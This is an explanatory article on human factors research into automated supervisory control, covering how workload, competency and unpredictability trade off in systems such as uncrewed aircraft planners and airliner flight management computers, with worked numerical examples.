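# Workload, competency and unpredictability in automated control: what human factors research has found

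## What do workload, competency and unpredictability mean in automated control?

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines to suit them. Since the 1970s, much of this research has dealt with automation, including autopilots, control systems in power stations and chemical plants, aids for air traffic controllers and, later, uncrewed vehicles and driving systems. In most of these settings, a machine handles moment-to-moment control while a person supervises it.

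Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity the job takes up. Competency is the ability of the person and the machine together to do the right thing in the situations they meet. Unpredictability is the person's inability to foresee what the automation will do. Christopher Miller, a researcher at the firm Smart Information Flow Technologies, and Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at George Mason University, argued in 2007 that the three trade off against one another. Testing that claim requires clearer definitions than everyday usage provides. People use "workload" for both the demands of a job and the strain those demands produce, and they often call a machine unpredictable when they only mean that it makes mistakes.

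### Supervisory control and the "Overfly" example

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automation, watches it and intervenes, instead of operating the process by hand. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a loop in which the operator uses displays and controls to interact with a computer, which interacts with the process through sensors and actuators. The operator is involved only intermittently. For example, a pilot can enter an altitude into the autopilot and check the altimeter now and then, while the autopilot makes the corrections that the pilot would make with the stick under manual control.

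Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives a small military example that shows how much this definition leaves open. An operator wants a picture of a target from an uncrewed aircraft. Miller calls the whole job "Overfly target" and defines it as getting an aircraft with a suitable sensor within an acceptable distance of the target and having it take images. The job is divided into smaller tasks: getting an aircraft airborne, flying it to the target, photographing the target, and a closing task labelled "Destage". Flying to the target is divided further into legs between waypoints (fixed points on the route). Some tasks also allow more than one method; to get an aircraft airborne, for example, the operator can launch one or requisition one that is already in the air.

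The operator can give commands at any level of this hierarchy. At the top, the operator commands "Overfly", and planning software picks an aircraft, works out a route and flies it. One level down, the operator orders an aircraft to take off and then fly to the target, but the software still chooses the aircraft and route. At the bottom, the operator gives the waypoints one by one. All three are supervisory control, because even there the autopilot keeps the aircraft on course between waypoints. They differ in how many decisions the operator makes and how many of the automation's decisions the operator has to anticipate or check.

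### Taskload and mental workload

Taskload is the demand the work places on the operator. In the Overfly case, it includes the number of aircraft and targets, the rate at which radio messages arrive, and the time allowed for answering them. An observer can measure all of these without knowing anything about the operator. Mental workload is the share of the operator's limited mental capacity that the taskload takes up.

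Two operators with the same taskload can have different workloads. Suppose that four messages arrive each minute and a new operator needs 12 seconds to read and answer each one. The messages then take up 48 seconds of every minute, or 80 per cent of the operator's time. An experienced operator who needs six seconds per message spends 40 per cent, so the workload measured by time is half as large. This measure is crude because workload also depends on effort, and six seconds of copying a number does not take the same effort as six seconds of mental arithmetic.

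The example also shows why workload depends on more than the task. *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Hooey, Kaber and colleagues, 2017) follows an older account by Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland, in which workload arises from the task's requirements, the circumstances in which it is performed, and the operator's skills, behaviour and perceptions. The paper sorts the sources of workload into four groups: the environment (such as poor visibility), the task (such as time pressure), the equipment (the vehicle, its payload and its data link) and the operator (such as proficiency). Only some of these sources are taskload in the narrow sense used here.

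Mental workload also has parts. Hooey and colleagues separate perceptual load, the effort of detecting and identifying things, from the load of processing information and the load of selecting and carrying out a response. An operator in the Overfly case bears perceptual load while searching a cluttered map for the right aircraft symbol, processing load while judging whether a proposed route stays clear of a threat, and response load while choosing and entering a new waypoint. Two interfaces could therefore produce the same total workload but distribute it differently among the three.

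Researchers use "overload" for demands that exceed what the operator can handle and "underload" for long periods with too little to do. Hooey and colleagues report general agreement that both conditions exist but no agreement on how to draw their boundaries objectively.

### How researchers measure workload

Researchers cannot measure workload directly, so they infer it from what operators report, how well operators perform a second task at the same time, or physiological changes in operators.

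The best-known way of asking is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland developed in the 1980s; Hooey and colleagues describe it as arguably the most widely used workload measure. After a task the operator rates six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so that a high number is bad on every scale. The operator then goes through the 15 possible pairs of these items and picks, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times an item wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the weighted average:

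TLX score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Invented figures for an Overfly mission show how this works.

| Item | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 15 | 855 |

The score is 855 ÷ 15, or 57. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, which for the same operator is about 44. A reader comparing scores from two experiments should check which version each team used. The method is inexpensive and doesn't interrupt the task, but the operator usually answers afterwards from memory, and a single score covers both the quiet and busy stretches of a mission.

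A secondary task measures workload by how much capacity the main task leaves over. The experimenter tells the operator to put the main task first and use any spare attention for something simple, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. If the operator responds more slowly or misses more tones while performance on the main task holds steady, the experimenter infers that the main task is taking more capacity. The instruction about priority is essential, because if the operator puts the tones first, responses to them no longer measure spare capacity. The choice of secondary task is also essential. Listening for tones may compete very little with watching a map, so responses to the tones may reflect capacity that the operator could not have used to watch the map more. Some experimenters instead time the operator's answers to routine radio calls, which are already part of the job.

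Bodily signals can be recorded continuously. The pupil widens with mental effort, but it reacts far more strongly to light, so experimenters have to control the brightness of the screen and the room. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall under mental effort but also changes with breathing and movement. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Analysts split the signal into frequency bands and typically look for a rise in theta activity (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second) at the front of the head and a fall in alpha activity (roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second) further back.

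Signals from the brain, heart and eyes are most useful when the operator does little that can be observed. In Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Glenn Wilson points out that operators of highly automated systems mainly monitor, which leaves few actions from which to judge whether they need help. He describes how researchers feed several of these signals into a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to distinguish mental states. They train it on recordings from that operator or a group of similar operators, then use it to estimate the operator's state during the task. This is difficult because the readings are noisy and individuals differ widely, as Cummings and colleagues stress. Ratings, secondary tasks and bodily signals also do not always agree, so a claim that a design "reduces workload" is incomplete unless the measure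 is specified.

### Competency, reliability and operator skill

Competency is the ability of the whole human-machine system to do the right thing across the situations it meets. In the Overfly case, the system consists of the operator, the aircraft, the planning software and the interface between them. It is competent to the extent that it returns usable pictures despite crosswinds, low cloud, closed airspace or data link dropouts, and abandons the mission when it should. A system that works well in clear weather but fails in all other conditions has low competency if the weather is often bad.

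Reliability is a narrower term, meaning the share of occasions on which the automation gives the correct output. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe a battlefield simulation in which Rovira and colleagues set this share deliberately. Participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. A decision aid gave recommendations that were correct 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other, whether or not participants followed them.

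Operator skill is what the person can do unaided, including taking over by hand. It contributes to competency only when the person can use it. An expert pilot's skill adds nothing if the pilot cannot see that the aircraft has left its route, or if the interface has no command for changing the route.

A little arithmetic shows how the three fit together. Let *r* be the reliability of the route planner, *c* the share of its bad routes that the operator catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its good routes that the operator wrongly replaces with bad ones. The system then flies a good route on a share of missions equal to

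*r* + (1 − *r*) × *c* − *r* × *f*

If 80 per cent of the planner's routes are good, and an operator corrects half of the bad routes but spoils 5 per cent of the good ones, the share of good routes rises to 0.80 + 0.10 − 0.04, or 86 per cent. If the operator corrects only a tenth of the bad routes and spoils just as many good ones, the share falls to 78 per cent, which is worse than the planner alone. The share of bad routes corrected (*c*) and the share of good routes spoiled (*f*) both depend on the operator's skill, how much attention the operator can spare, and how well the display shows what is wrong.

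This sum still covers only one mix of missions. Competency depends on which situations count, how often each occurs and how much harm an error does in each. An 86 per cent success rate in a training area may be of very little use to a commander who needs to predict performance in a mountain range in winter.

### Unpredictability and situation awareness

Unpredictability is the operator's inability to foresee what the automation will do and when. It depends on both the machine and what a person knows about it, so the same planning software can be predictable to the engineer who wrote it and unpredictable to an operator in the first week of training. Unpredictability can fall without any change to the planning software if the operator learns how it works or gets a display that shows the next turn in advance.

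Reliable automation can be highly unpredictable. A route planner, for example, might always find a safe path to the target with enough fuel to return. It uses wind, fuel and traffic data that the operator never sees, and it recalculates whenever the data change. If the aircraft turns sharply north halfway to the target, the turn is correct, but the operator could not have predicted it and cannot immediately tell it from a fault.

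A program that marks vehicles in the aircraft's pictures might miss every vehicle parked under trees. In wooded country it may be wrong half the time, which makes it unreliable. But an operator who knows about the trees can still predict where it will fail and search those parts of the picture by eye. A reliability figure alone would not help the operator do this, because it doesn't show where the errors occur.

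Unpredictability differs from randomness. The route planner above need not contain any random step. Given the same data, it will produce the same path every time, and the operator is surprised only because they don't have that data. A designer might also make a patrol route random on purpose, so that an enemy cannot learn it. The operator then cannot foresee the next leg but may know for certain that the aircraft will stay inside a given area and land by noon. Unpredictability therefore also depends on how much detail the operator needs to know.

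Situation awareness, a related concept, is the operator's understanding of everything relevant, including the automation. Cummings and colleagues use the three levels that the researcher Mica Endsley set out in 1995: perceiving the important cues, comprehending the situation, and projecting how it will develop. In the Overfly case, an operator perceives a fuel reading and a headwind, comprehends that the aircraft is burning more fuel than planned, and projects that it will have to turn back before it reaches the target. An operator can reach one level without reaching the next.

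Unpredictability mostly concerns one part of projection, which is anticipating what the planner will do. An operator may correctly foresee the weather, the enemy's actions and the fuel level, yet have no idea how the planner will respond to them. Someone who knows the planner's rules thoroughly can also fail to notice the headwind that will trigger them.

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique measures situation awareness by stopping a simulation without warning, hiding the displays and asking the operator what is happening and what is about to happen. Cummings and colleagues note that the interruptions may disturb the task and that people who expect questions may watch the screen differently. The common alternative is to have operators rate their own awareness, but people who have missed something generally do not know that they missed it.

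### Levels, stages and degree of automation

Workload, competency and unpredictability all depend on how much the machine does, which also needs a definition. The oldest definition still in wide use comes from a 1978 report on undersea vehicles by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their scale ranks ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Here is the scale applied to the choice of a route in the Overfly case.

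| Level | How the aircraft gets its route |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator works out the route with no help from the computer. |
| 2 | The computer lists all the possible routes. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few. |
| 4 | The computer suggests one route. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. |
| 6 | The computer carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. |
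| 7 | The computer carries it out and then always informs the operator. |
| 8 | The computer carries it out and informs the operator only on request. |
| 9 | The computer carries it out and informs the operator only if its own program calls for that. |
| 10 | The computer selects and carries out the route without any reference to the operator. |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator does nothing. Cummings and colleagues describe the Patriot air-defence missile system, which has a mode at each level. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In the automatic mode, the launch goes ahead unless the operator rejects the computer's decision within roughly 15 seconds.

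Miller observes that this scale ranks the machine's authority and leaves largely open what the machine has authority over. A computer might operate at level 10 when it trims the wings and at level 2 when it helps to choose a target. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens filled part of that gap by dividing a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation:

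- Information acquisition is the gathering of data. In the Overfly case, automation at this stage points and adjusts the aircraft's sensors.
- Information analysis combines the data and draws inferences, for example a forecast of the fuel left on arrival.
- Decision selection picks a course of action, such as one route out of several.
- Action implementation carries it out, which here means flying the route.

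Many writers group acquisition and analysis together as "information automation", and selection and implementation as "decision automation". A system can automate some of these stages more than others. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles. Its automation is relatively high for acquisition, analysis and decision selection but low for implementation, so that a human keeps control over carrying out the action.

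Wickens, in his part of Hancock and colleagues, defines the degree of automation by both the machine's authority on the ten-level scale and how late in the four stages the automation works. A planner that flies its own route unless vetoed has a higher degree of automation than one that waits for approval, because it has more authority. A program that recommends a route has a higher degree than one that only draws the weather on a map, because selecting a route comes later than analysing data.

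These comparisons are easy because one system is higher on one measure and at least equal on the other. But suppose one design gathers and analyses all the data and leaves the decision to the operator, while another leaves the analysis to the operator and then suggests a single route. The first has more authority at the early stages, and the second reaches a later stage. Researchers need a rule for weighing authority against stage to decide which has the higher degree of automation, and those who choose different rules may rank the two designs in opposite orders.

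Miller treats the four stages as a coarse grouping of specific tasks and prefers to name the tasks themselves, as in the Overfly hierarchy. He also specifies which resources the automation may use. A planner might be free to take any aircraft from its own company but need permission to take one from the battalion. Authority can also differ between tasks in the same mission. In one of his examples, the automation needs approval for how it gets an aircraft airborne, has full authority over the flight to the target, and may only recommend how to take the photograph. A single level number for that mission would leave out most of what the operator needs to know about it.

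## Why are the three said to trade off against one another?

The division of work between a person and a machine can change while the system is running. Software might take over route planning when the operator gets busy and hand it back afterwards. The claim that workload, competency and unpredictability trade off against one another grew out of a dispute over whether the machine or the operator should make these changes.

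### Billings and Woods's warning

In static automation, the designer fixes what the machine does, so the division of work is the same on a quiet day as in an emergency. During the 1980s several researchers proposed adaptive automation, in which the system changes its own role during operation. W. B. Rouse introduced an early version, "adaptive aiding", in 1988. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the basic idea as supporting people only when their performance is in jeopardy. Supporters hoped to avoid known problems with static automation, such as operators relying on it too much or losing their manual skills.

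*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) explains how an adaptive system works. The system is modelled on a good human assistant, who provides what is needed without being asked. Sensors and data feeds supply information about the operator, the task, the machine and the surroundings. One part of the software uses this information to assess the situation, and another picks a change in response. For instance, if physiological readings suggest that workload is high, the software can give low-priority tasks to the automation until the operator has finished the most important one.

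Automation can change how information is presented as well as who does a task. Feigh and her co-authors describe a Communications Scheduler for soldiers, which takes over sorting messages when it detects high workload. It also reorders the messages and stops presenting each one as it arrives, so that soldiers can fetch them when they have time. This reduces the demands on their attention, but a soldier who doesn't realise that the scheduler has switched on could easily assume that nobody has sent anything.

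According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, Charles Billings and David Woods cautioned in a 1994 book chapter about aviation that truly adaptive systems may cause problems because users may be unable to predict what the system will do. Pilots have to predict how any autopilot will carry out its tasks. An adaptive autopilot's tasks can change, so pilots also have to predict which tasks it will be handling.

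According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, automation can weaken situation awareness by taking the operator out of active control, and automation that comes on unpredictably may weaken it further. A system designed to reduce workload may then increase it. They also note that several simulation studies suggest the opposite, but consider it unclear whether those results would hold in practice.

How predictable an adaptive system is depends partly on what triggers the change. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list critical events, the operator's measured performance, physiological readings, a model that estimates when operators will struggle, and combinations of these. In one of their examples, an aircraft activates all its defences whenever a certain kind of weapon delivery begins, a rule the pilot can learn before take-off. If the trigger is a performance score that falls below a threshold,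 the pilot would need to know both the score and the threshold. If it is a brain signal, the pilot cannot observe it without an extra display.

One disadvantage of the event-based rule, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also point out, is that it takes no account of how the operator is coping. The defences come on in the same way whether the pilot is overwhelmed or in full control. A system that used more information about the pilot could time its help better, but the pilot would find it harder to predict when that help was coming.

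### Adaptive and adaptable automation

The obvious remedy is to let the operator decide when the automation's role changes. Automation that works this way is called adaptable, while automation in which the system decides is called adaptive. Johnson (2025) makes the same distinction and treats who can change the allocation, and when, as a central design choice. Usage varies, though. Miller calls Playbook, his software for delegating tasks, a type of adaptive automation architecture, although the operator directs it.

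In the Overfly mission, for example, an adaptive design would have the planner take over the choice of waypoints when the operator falls behind in answering messages. An adaptable design would have the operator press one button to hand over that choice and another to take it back. The planner and its routes could be identical in both designs.

The button removes one source of surprise, because operators know when they have pressed it. But they now have to notice that they are getting busy, judge whether the planner would help, and remember to take the task back. This adds work when they have the least capacity to spare. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, citing Miller and Parasuraman's 2007 article, describe a trade-off in which unpredictability increases if the system invokes the automation and workload increases if the user does.

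They write cautiously that unpredictability will "presumably" be lower if the user invokes the automation, and that involving the user "can" increase workload. They regard the evidence for adaptable automation as preliminary and say much more work is needed to find out whether its benefits hold under high workload and stress. Later experiments that directly compared the two kinds of invocation have mixed implications for the trade-off.

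Designers can choose options between the two extremes. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that, at least at first, developers evaluate adaptive systems that leave decision authority with the operator. The system can ask permission before it invokes automation, or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. The operator has to answer every request for permission but needs to respond to an announcement only to object, though an operator who misses the announcement may still be surprised. For some safety responses, they would let the system act without the crew's permission.

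Operators can also decide in advance when automation will take over a task. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an experimental aid for army helicopter crews, lets the operator specify the conditions before the mission, when the crew is less busy. This also makes the automation more predictable, provided that the crew remember the conditions and can tell when one applies. But somebody has to anticipate the conditions, so this helps less in a situation that nobody thought of.

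### How competency enters the argument

The two-way trade-off between workload and unpredictability leaves out the easiest way to reduce both, which is to make the system do less. An operator who always sends the aircraft along the same fixed route has little to decide or foresee, but the aircraft will fail whenever weather or enemy fire closes that route.

Miller and colleagues compared adaptive and adaptable interfaces in a 2005 conference paper, two years before his article with Parasuraman. In the three-way tradeoff associated with this work, people and machines can reach a given level of competency only through some mix of workload and unpredictability. Greater competency requires more of one or the other, unless the design improves.

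The argument is that a competent system, one that does the right thing across many situations, has to adjust its response to wind, fuel, traffic and other conditions. Either the operator or the machine must take in those conditions and choose the response. If the operator does this, it uses mental capacity. If the machine does it, the operator saves capacity only by leaving some of the reasoning undone, and so often cannot predict what the machine will do.

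According to Miller, delegating a task reduces a supervisor's workload only if the supervisor also hands over some authority to decide how to do it. He illustrates different degrees of delegation with travel arrangements. One supervisor tells a subordinate only to get him to Los Angeles on Monday. Another also names the booking site, asks for a non-stop flight if possible, and mentions the car and the hotel. The longer instruction takes more thought, but it leaves fewer ways for the itinerary to differ from what the supervisor had in mind.

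The steps on Sheridan and Verplank's scale therefore combine workload, competency and unpredictability in different proportions. If the automation only has to report afterwards, the supervisor can foresee its decisions no better than if it had full authority, although the report helps the supervisor work out what happened. A veto helps only if the supervisor uses it in time, which Miller warns may not happen. Requiring prior approval prevents unseen acts, but the supervisor must give some attention to every plan.

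The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that predicting a decision takes about as much effort as making it, which is often false. Anyone can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating when the room gets cold, without calculating anything. An operator may foresee that a planner will avoid closed airspace without knowing which way the aircraft will go around it. The argument is therefore strongest where decisions depend on many facts and the operator needs to predict them in detail, and much weaker where a simple rule covers the cases that matter.

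In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) proposed delegation interfaces, which let operators hand over tasks at a level of detail they choose. They argued that these interfaces could improve performance while keeping workload manageable. Their position is compatible with the trade-off only if the trade-off applies to a given design and a better design can ease it.

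### A worked example

In an invented example, an operator supervises a group of uncrewed aircraft. Sixty times an hour, an aircraft's route is blocked and the operator has to decide on a new one. Each decision takes 50 seconds, so the operator is busy for 3,000 seconds an hour, or 83 per cent of the time.

A planner can handle 40 of these decisions. If the operator delegates them outright, the remaining 20 take 1,000 seconds and the operator is busy only 28 per cent of the time. For each delegated decision, the planner sends the aircraft round to the left, round to the right, or into a climb. The operator cannot see the planner's data and regards the three manoeuvres as equally likely.

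Information theory measures what the operator cannot foresee in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among three carries about 1.58. If the 40 choices are independent, they add up to about 63 bits an hour.

The operator could instead require the planner to show each choice and wait for approval. If each approval takes 20 seconds, 40 approvals take 800 seconds and the operator is busy 50 per cent of the time. No delegated act surprises the operator when it happens, but the operator still cannot predict an hour ahead what the planner will propose. Approving only half of the choices gives a result in between.

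Now suppose the developers add a fourth option, holding position until the route clears. This widens the system's competency, because holding is sometimes the only right answer. If the operator considers all four options equally likely, each choice carries two bits, and delegating outright leaves the operator with 80 bits of uncertainty an hour. Approving each choice still removes this uncertainty, but checking it against three alternatives instead of two takes longer, say 25 seconds instead of 20.

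| Arrangement | Busy time per hour | Share of time busy | Unforeseen bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator makes all 60 decisions | 3,000 s | 83% | 0 |
| 40 delegated outright, three options | 1,000 s | 28% | 63 |
| 40 delegated, half approved, three options | 1,400 s | 39% | 32 |
| 40 delegated, all approved, three options | 1,800 s | 50% | 0 |
| 40 delegated outright, four options | 1,000 s | 28% | 80 |
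| 40 delegated, all approved, four options | 2,000 s | 56% | 0 |

With a fourth option, an operator who wants to stay busy 39 per cent of the time can approve only 16 of the 40 choices, down from 20 with three options, and the unforeseen part rises from 32 to 48 bits. To keep the unforeseen part at 32 bits, the operator would have to be busy about 45 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice between adaptive and adaptable automation. So far, everyone has known which 40 of the 60 hourly decisions go to the planner. An adaptive system might instead pick them based on its reading of the operator's state. If the operator knows only that two decisions in three will go to the planner, the uncertainty over who will handle each one is about 0.92 bits, or 55 bits an hour over all 60. In an adaptable system, the operator assigns each decision, which removes that uncertainty.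 If each assignment takes five seconds, busy time under outright delegation rises from 28 to 36 per cent.

A harmless detour can count for as many bits as one that takes the aircraft over an enemy position. The number of bits also depends on what the operator knows. Suppose that, after some training, the operator can guess correctly four times out of five which of the three original options the planner will choose, and the other two are equally likely the rest of the time. The 63 bits then fall to about 37, with no additional time spent on approvals during the mission.

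### What "not orthogonal" means

In this example, the operator can gain foresight only by spending more time. This is the trade-off claim, and it holds for a fixed design, including the planner, the display and the operator's training. If a better display cut approval from 20 seconds to 10, the operator could foresee every act and be busy 39 per cent of the time instead of 50. A display that slowed approval to 30 seconds would raise busy time to 61 per cent with no benefit.

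Workload, competency and unpredictability are also not orthogonal, meaning that a change in one can cause a change in another even when nobody has altered the division of work. This claim is separate from the trade-off and sometimes leads to the opposite prediction.

Surprises can add to the operator's workload. Not every unforeseen act is a surprise, since the operator may be content with a detour on either side. But suppose that eight of the 40 acts delegated each hour make the operator stop for 60 seconds to find out what is going on. That adds 480 seconds of work an hour, raising the share of time the operator is busy under outright delegation from 28 to 41 per cent. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* describes higher workload and inefficient operations as the best outcome of such events, and disaster as the worst.

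The result depends on how many acts surprise the operator. Let *a* be the number of choices the operator approves each hour and *q* the share of unapproved acts that cause a surprise. Busy time in seconds is then

1,000 + 20*a* + 60*q* × (40 − *a*)

Each additional approval takes 20 seconds and saves an average of 60*q* seconds of diagnosis. With eight surprises in 40, *q* is 0.2, so each approval adds a net eight seconds of work, and the trade-off remains but is less steep. If *q* is greater than one third, approval saves more time than it takes. With 16 surprises in 40, for example, the operator is busy 54 per cent of the time under outright delegation and 50 per cent when approving everything. Outright delegation is then worse for both workload and unpredictability.

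An hourly average also leaves out when the surprises occur. If three of the eight fall within the same five minutes, the operator spends 180 seconds diagnosing them and another 83 on the usual share of ordinary decisions. The operator is then busy for 88 per cent of that period, which is more than the average when an operator makes all 60 decisions by hand.

A heavier workload can also make the planner harder to predict. An operator who is busy 83 per cent of the time has ten minutes an hour left to watch the planner and learn how it behaves, compared with about 43 minutes for one who is busy 28 per cent of the time. A busy operator is likely to miss more of the signs that would have helped them foresee the next turn, and the resulting surprises then take up more of their time.

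Competency affects the other two factors and depends on them. Feigh and colleagues note that giving part of a job to automation, while a person remains responsible for the outcome, creates extra work in monitoring, communicating and coordinating. In the example, the monitoring time would be added to the 28 per cent. In a set of slides on the promises made for automation, Woods contrasts the promised flexibility with a growth in features, options and modes that creates new demands on people and new kinds of error. On this view, the fourth option would place demands on the operator even in hours when the planner never used it, because the operator has to learn it and keep it in mind.

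Approval also changes competency, since an operator who checks the planner's choices may correct some bad ones and spoil some good ones. Comparing the arrangements in the table with and without approval therefore shows the trade-off only if we also count how often the system did the right thing.

### A conceptual model, not a measured law

The trade-off is a conceptual model of three things a designer cares about. According to the model, improving one of them in a given design will make another worse, but the model does not quantify the effect. Competency across all situations and unpredictability have no agreed units, and no equation converts points on the NASA-TLX into either. The worked example has exact figures only because they come from its assumptions.

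Such a model can still be useful during design. If a developer claims that a new planner will cope with more situations and reduce the operator's workload, the model is a reminder to consider what the operator will no longer be able to foresee. The developer can then test for surprises before the system enters service. But being useful in this way does not make the model's predictions reliable. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning ask why human factors design guidance seems so committed to levels-of-automation frameworks, whose predictive value they consider questionable. Their criticism does not concern the three-way trade-off, but the same question applies to it.

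The model may be able to explain any result. If a new display reduces both workload and unpredictability, a defender can say that the trade-off did not apply because the design changed. If operators with less foresight have more work, the defender can say that the factors are not orthogonal. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but if one is always available, the model gives designers very little help in predicting what will happen.

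A fair test would therefore keep the automation, display and training the same, and change only who invokes the automation or whether the operator has to approve its choices. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues varied invocation in roughly this way in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Experimenters would need to measure how well the whole system performed across a stated range of situations, how much work the operator had, and how well the operator could predict what the automation would do. They would also need to record time spent on surprises separately from time spent on approvals and assignments.

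It would count against the trade-off if, in such a test, operators who invoked the automation themselves had fewer surprises, no more work and equally good results. Surprises would have to be rare in both conditions, because otherwise the time saved on diagnosing them could offset the extra work of invoking the automation. One such experiment would show only that the trade-off was negligible for one system, but the same finding across many tasks, including busy ones, would leave little reason to expect it elsewhere. If experimenters made automation much harder to predict and operators' workload and performance did not change, that would weaken the claim that the factors are not orthogonal.

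The competency part of the model is the most exposed to counterexamples. It fits systems that become more competent by gaining options or using more data, like the planner with its fourth option. But systems can also become more competent by making fewer mistakes. If a better controller stops an aircraft from drifting off course in crosswinds, the aircraft copes with more situations and its operator finds it easier to predict. The operator probably has less to do as well. A defender could reply that this is an improvement in design, but then the model needs a way to predict which gains in competency will increase workload or unpredictability.

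## When does automation reduce the operator's workload, and when does it add to it?

The trade-off depends on the operator getting some mental capacity back by handing a task to a machine. This often happens. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that workload tended to fall as the degree of automation rose, provided that the automation was working properly. But somebody still has to set up the automation, watch it and fit other people's work around it, and sometimes this takes more effort than the original task did.

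### The work that automation creates

Earl Wiener, a University of Miami researcher who studied airline crews, found in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that new cockpits required less physical work but demanded a lot of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. Counting only control movements would therefore overestimate how much effort the automation had saved. Wiener also concluded that automation requires more coordination within the crew. For example, when one pilot changes the route on a keypad, the other may not know unless told.

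Some of this work recurs every time the automation acts, and some arises only when the plan changes. Suppose that a decision takes *m* seconds by hand and *c* seconds to check when a planner makes it. Setting up the planner takes *S* seconds, and *n* decisions arise before the operator has to set it up again. The planner saves time only if

*n* × (*m* − *c*) > *S*

In the earlier example, the operator took 50 seconds to make a decision by hand and 20 seconds to approve one from the planner. If setting up the planner takes 180 seconds, the planner saves time only when more than six decisions follow. Over 40 decisions, the operator spends 980 seconds instead of 2,000. But if the plan changes after four decisions, the operator spends 260 seconds on work that would have taken 200 by hand. Because the saving depends on how long the plan lasts, a measurement taken on a quiet day with a stable plan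 is a poor guide to the workload on a day when the plan keeps changing.

### Clumsy automation

The timing of the set-up work also matters. In 1988 Wiener described automation that saves work when operators have little to do and adds work when they are busy. Woods, Dekker and colleagues credit him with the term "clumsy automation" in *Clumsy Use of Technology*. Slides from the 2012 GSAW workshop on satellite ground systems include his complaint that some automated cockpits created "bottlenecks where pilots are least able to deal with them".

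The standard example of automation adding to workload is a late change of runway. An airliner's flight management system is a computer that holds the route, speeds and altitude limits and can direct the autopilot. The crew enters most of this information before departure or while cruising, when they have time to check it. If air traffic control assigns a different runway during the descent, the crew has to select the new runway and arrival route on a keypad, check that the parts of the route join up, and make sure the altitude limits are still there. Meanwhile, they are slowing the aircraft, setting the flaps and answering the radio. In an older cockpit they would mostly have retuned a receiver, found another chart and turned as the controller instructed.

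Flight Safety Foundation (2010) describes a common situation in which crews lose track of the automation. The pilots reprogram the computer but do not notice that the descent mode has changed or the altitude limits have dropped out, and the aircraft crosses a point on the route at the wrong height.

Automation can lower a pilot's average workload while raising its peak, as an invented example shows. Suppose a flight has 50 minutes of cruise and a 10-minute approach, and the pilot has four minutes to deal with a runway change. Flying by hand, the pilot is busy for half of the cruise and 70 per cent of the approach, and the runway change adds one minute of work. With the flight management system, the pilot is busy for 20 per cent of the cruise and 60 per cent of the approach, but the runway change adds three minutes.

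| | By hand | With the flight management system |
|---|---|---|
| Work during the cruise | 25 min | 10 min |
| Work during the approach | 8 min | 9 min |
| Average share of time busy | 55% | 32% |
| Work due in the four minutes after the change | 3.8 min (95%) | 5.4 min (135%) |

The system saves the pilot 14 minutes of work over the flight. But for four minutes, it gives the pilot more work than anyone could do, so some tasks have to wait or go unchecked. A workload rating collected after landing could still easily be lower than one for the manual flight.

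Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied pilots of the Boeing 757 at two American airlines over three years. They were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload. He concluded that workload may increase or decrease, and that crews spend less time looking outside near the airport. Roscoe (1992), an aviation doctor, reported specialists' concern that workload in glass cockpits might rise during the phases of flight that were already busiest, perhaps beyond what two pilots could safely manage. These opinions and observations can show that pilots noticed a problem, but not how high workload rose at its peaks.

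Measuring a peak in workload requires readings every few seconds. In *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* (Boehm, Matzke and colleagues, 2021), participants had to keep three, five or seven simulated uncrewed aircraft fuelled. They moved the cursor over an aircraft to see its fuel level and clicked to refuel it. As a secondary task, they pressed a foot pedal whenever they felt a buzzer vibrate, which happened every three to five seconds.

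Workload rose with the number of aircraft, but it also rose and fell within seconds, depending on what had just happened. These changes were hard to predict from the events alone. Measures of how well the participant was keeping track of the fuel levels predicted them much better. A designer therefore cannot find the peaks in workload just by counting radio calls or route changes. Boehm and colleagues did not compare automated with manual control, so their experiment supports the method of looking for clumsy automation but doesn't show how common it is.

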